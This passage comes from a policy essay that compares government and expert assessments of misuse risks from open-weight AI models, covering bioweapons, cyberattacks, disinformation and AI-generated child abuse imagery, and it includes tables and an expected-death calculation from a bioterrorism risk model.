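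The institute has measured AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery the least, though this risk has the longest record of actual misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that had given evidence to the Lords, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The charity noted that many more open-source video models became available that year. It cautioned that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the true increase may be larger or smaller than 260-fold.

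The law is one likely reason for the lack of tests. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed in a parliamentary answer that creating or possessing this material is illegal even when AI makes it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A researcher who checked whether a model could produce it might commit a crime. Narayan said in January 2026 that the Crime and Policing Bill, which has since become law, would ban AI tools made to produce it and let developers test whether their models can. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* records the charity's support for such testing.

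The institute's own contribution has been practical advice. It helped to shape the new law and, as AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains, wrote a safety protocol with the child-protection organisation Thorn for developers and sites that host models. Thorn (2025) describes the protocol as covering every stage from training to moderation. Hosting sites matter particularly for open models because they can refuse to distribute a generator that someone has altered to make abuse images. Legal testing could eventually produce figures like those for cyberattack, but offenders often fine-tune a model after downloading it, so testing only the developer's version would miss much of the danger.

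## Why the assessments weigh the same harms differently

The table compares eight assessments, beginning with the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. Each cell summarises an assessment's conclusions at the time.

| Assessment | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Disinformation | Sexual abuse imagery | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government, discussion paper, October 2023 | Limited effect so far; experts disagree | Likely to get significantly worse | Some evidence of use | No section on it | Hard to monitor or reverse, but essential for innovation |
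| UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | Attempts in one of five scenarios | A present risk that will grow | A present risk that will grow | Not rated | More misuse, but more scrutiny |
| UK government, Annex B, October 2023 | Physical barriers remain to 2025 | In the top category | Rising to match digital risks | In the top category | A security concern if safeguards are weak |
| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024 | Catastrophic, but "not likely" in three years | Minor to moderate; catastrophic if far more advanced | Minor to moderate | Minor to moderate | A credible risk, but a ban would be disproportionate |
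| International AI Safety Report, May 2024 | No strong evidence of a current risk | Basic tasks only | Cheap to produce; effect disputed | Brief mention | Question put off |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Some help with planning, mainly for experts | Low and medium complexity | Effect still disputed | Well established, but poorly counted | Judge by marginal risk |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Developers cannot rule out help for novices | Strong evidence of real use | Real, but not yet widespread | Well documented, but poorly counted | Assess before release |
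| UK AI Security Institute, 2025–2026 | Models beat experts on some tests | Open models months behind closed ones | Small open models can persuade | Not measured | Audit models and filter training data first |

Models improved between 2023 and 2026, which explains much of the change down the columns for biological weapons and cyberattack. It explains little of the differences between the top four rows, because the government published its three papers on the same day and the Lords committee reported only fourteen weeks later. All four covered nearly the same technology, so most of their disagreement comes from how they assessed it.

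### Time horizon and severity

Annex B covers about eighteen months, while the Lords committee looked three years ahead and the Government Office for Science looked to 2030. A longer period does not by itself change the order of the risks. If rates stay constant, doubling the period roughly doubles the expected harm from both fraud and epidemics. The period matters when authors sort risks by likelihood or expect an obstacle to weaken later.

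In Annex B, the UK government put the most likely harms first. It thought the barriers to making weapons were falling, and it saw a realistic possibility that generative AI would speed up related technologies, including biotechnology, by 2025. But it expected the resulting increase in risk to come mostly after 2025, so much of the biological danger lay outside the period it was assessing.

The Lords committee took its severity scale from the National Risk Register, which looks two years ahead for malicious risks and five for others, but chose a three-year period for itself. The Government Office for Science could include terrorists seeking biological weapons in its scenarios for 2030 because it did not have to estimate how likely that was. Annex A warns that "scenarios are not predictions", but they still influence planning, since the Government Office for Science reports that officials across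 government have used the 2023 set widely. Officials planning from those scenarios would prepare for an attempted biological attack, whereas Annex B would lead them to start with fraud.

The assessments also measure severity differently. Annex B defines safety and security as the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy" of the population, so millions of people losing money to scams, or thousands of children appearing in abuse images, can count as a very large impact even if no one dies. The Lords committee counted deaths, casualties and pounds, which gives more weight to epidemics and explosions than to humiliation and fear. This probably explains most of the difference between Annex B's top rating for abuse imagery and the committee's "minor to moderate".

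In its discussion paper, the UK Government listed physical, financial, mental and emotional harms from cyberattacks, as well as the loss of access to services, but did not use a common measure or add them up. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk in their report does not imply that it is likely or severe, so their chapters do not rank the risks.

### Uncertainty and marginal risk

When the evidence is thin, assessors have to decide what to assume. The Lords committee, with no agreed warning signs and little evidence of a coming catastrophe, concluded that one was "not likely". OpenAI and Anthropic added biological safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger. Both are reasonable, but they place the burden of proof on opposite sides. The 2026 rating for biological weapons relies partly on the companies' decisions, so some of the apparent increase in risk since 2024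 comes from greater caution, although the test results also became more worrying.

Annexes A and B also differ on the use of numerical estimates. Annex B expresses its judgements using the probability yardstick. In Annex A, published the same day, the UK government called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It warned that forecasts can draw on too narrow a range of expertise and that they work better alongside qualitative judgement.

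The assessments also differ in what they compared AI with. Annex B and the Lords committee rated the harm from AI in general, without isolating what the release of open weights would add. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report did assess that added harm, and it put sexual imagery ahead of biological weapons.

Judging by marginal risk lowers the rating of any harm that people could already cause easily, such as disinformation. A rating can also change over time as the alternatives change. A biological risk that looked small compared with web search in 2023 can look larger compared with a well-guarded closed model in 2026. Bengio and colleagues reasonably call such estimates complex and dependent on context.

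### Intelligence, testimony and published studies

Annex B drew partly on intelligence, which can reveal what criminals and hostile states are doing before researchers publish on it, but which the public cannot check. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, uses the same yardstick as Annex B. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. Chris Anley had told the Lords that his security firm had seen little direct evidence of AI in real attacks. The two accounts are compatible because he was describing past cases and the NCSC was making a forecast.

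Testimony also reflects what worries witnesses at the time. The Lords inquiry took place with a general election due by January 2025, and several prominent witnesses ranked disinformation among their main concerns, so the committee asked the government to pay particular attention to it. There is still little evidence of an effect outside the laboratory, though the witnesses may yet prove right.

DSIT describes the International AI Safety Report as a synthesis of current literature. Anyone can check this literature, but it is published late and covers only what researchers can study and publish, which leaves out classified biological research. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while evidence on risks from future capabilities still came from models, laboratory studies and theory. A method that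 gives most weight to solid evidence will tend to rank those future risks low, however severe they might be.

### How an unlikely harm can dominate

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimates the chance that a lone attacker or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic. It defines an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

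The model multiplies estimates of how many people could carry out an attack, how many of them would try, how many would get past the authorities, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die. Righetti then supposed that AI crossed two thresholds, enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and producing attack plans that experts judged satisfactory. Without further countermeasures, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

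These figures imply a death toll for each epidemic:

- Extra chance per year: 1.0% − 0.15% = 0.85%
- Extra expected deaths per year: 14,000 − 2,000 = 12,000
- Deaths per epidemic: 12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

Righetti's table gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. This probably differs from the headline results because those are medians from simulations, while 2.5 million looks like an average pulled up by the worst cases. The lower headline figure is the more cautious one to use here.

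At 1.0% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in three years is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. On the yardstick that is a "remote chance", the lowest category, and a minister who saw only that phrase might reasonably give the risk no further attention. Yet the extra expected deaths over the same three years come to 36,000, and the Lords committee's catastrophic level starts at just over 1,000.

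The comparison with the committee's scale is loose because the scale measures how bad an event would be if it happened, while the 36,000 deaths are an average over a roughly 97% chance of no such epidemic and a small chance of an enormous toll. The committee's forecast also concerned deaths in the UK, which has a little under 1% of the world's population. If deaths fell evenly across the world, about 300 of the 36,000 would be in the UK, which is "significant" on the scale but not catastrophic. An actual epidemic would kill about 12,000 people there. Whether the expected toll passes the threshold therefore depends on whether the government counts deaths abroad.

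### Weakening the assumptions

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the estimate and gave their own. Their median estimate of the annual chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The table compares their figures with Righetti's and with three more sceptical cases.

| Case | Extra chance per year | Deaths per epidemic | Extra expected deaths in three years |
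|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.85% | 1.4 million | 36,000 |
| Reviewers' medians | 0.5% | 1.2 million | 18,000 |
| AI adds a tenth as much risk | 0.085% | 1.4 million | 3,600 |
| Each epidemic is much smaller | 0.85% | 100,000 | 2,600 |
| Both of these | 0.085% | 100,000 | 260 |

The worldwide total stays above 1,000 deaths if only one of the assumptions is much too pessimistic, but not if both are. Righetti's uncertainty is even wider, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the annual chance with AI help. At 13% a year, the chance over three years would be about a third, which is "unlikely" rather than "remote" on the yardstick.

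The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound for biological risk as a whole. But it also depends on AI crossing both thresholds, and it covers AI in general, so open weights would account for only part of the increase. That part could be large if closed models refused to help and open ones did not, but one more release would add almost nothing if people could already download an equally capable model. If open release accounted for a quarter of the increase, the extra toll over three years would be 9,000 on Righetti's figures and 65 in the most sceptical case.

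### The case for putting documented harms first

A child whose image offenders have altered and shared is already a victim, and establishing this doesn't require a model with several uncertain factors. The most sceptical case above differs from Righetti's estimate by a factor of about 140. With inputs this uncertain, an analyst can probably rank biological weapons at the top of the list or lower down, depending on which result they want. Governments have good reason to hesitate before giving such a calculation more weight than thousands of police cases.

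The state also has duties to particular people. If it knows that someone is committing a crime against a child, it cannot excuse inaction by pointing to a larger expected benefit elsewhere. This is a strong reason to pursue offenders and help victims, but a weaker reason to neglect epidemics, because their victims would be just as real even though we don't yet know who they are.

Documented harms may also be easier to reduce. Police can count arrests, and hosting sites can count the image generators they remove. A biosecurity programme is much harder to judge, because most three-year periods would pass without an attack whether or not the programme worked. Spending should go where it prevents the most harm, which may not be where the total harm is greatest.

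This argument does not clearly favour either side, though. A measure that prevented 1% of the added biological risk would save 120 expected lives a year on Righetti's estimate, but fewer than one in the most sceptical case. The expected-harm argument justifies inexpensive precautions against biological misuse, and perhaps some expensive ones, but not taking investigators away from child abuse cases.

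Governments can usually screen DNA orders and investigate abuse images at the same time, because different people do each job. The two harms compete more directly for ministers' attention and for space in legislation.

### Which models a release policy would cover

A rule about "open-weight models" covers very different kinds of AI. Bengio and colleagues list language systems, image generators, video generators and tools that predict the structure of biological molecules as separate types of general-purpose AI. Each of the four harms comes mainly from one or two of these types, so a release rule written to address one harm may do nothing about another.

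Abuse imagery comes largely from image and video generators, often small ones, so keeping the weights of the most advanced language models private would barely affect it. Developers can do more by removing sexual content from a generator's data before training, and hosting sites can help after release by refusing altered versions.

Biological risk involves both language models and biological design tools. Language models matter mainly because they might help people with little training. There is a reasonable case for withholding the weights of a language model that passes a dangerous threshold, especially if closed models of similar ability have strong safeguards. But a rule that applied only to large language models would miss biological design tools, which might matter more in the worst cases. Righetti's estimate rises from 14,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year if AI also helps attackers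 identify dangerous viruses, and some researchers fear design tools could help with that task. Controls on who can use the most hazardous tools and datasets would address this risk more directly than a general limit on open weights.

Language models that write and run code are the relevant models for cyberattacks. Filtering their training data might make them useless for ordinary programming, so delaying the release of their weights is more promising. If a developer gives defenders a closed version six months before publishing the weights, the defenders can find and fix flaws first. The delay helps only if organisations install the fixes and no other developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Multi-factor authentication and offline backups protect a hospital whichever model the attacker uses.

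Release policy can do least about disinformation, because persuasive open models are already available. Whether propaganda reaches an audience also depends more on social media companies than on model developers.

Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how openly to release an advanced model according to its tested risks. They say it makes little sense to judge all models alike, since some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Their proposal would suit biological and cyber risks from leading language models, but it would probably miss most of the image generators that offenders use, because it focuses on highly capable general-purpose models.

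Release tests would work better if they matched the harms each type of model could cause. A language model would need tests in biology and hacking, an image generator tests for abuse imagery, and a protein design tool a specialist review. A small company publishing an image generator would not have to pay for a virology test, which would spare open developers some of the unnecessary costs that worried the Lords.
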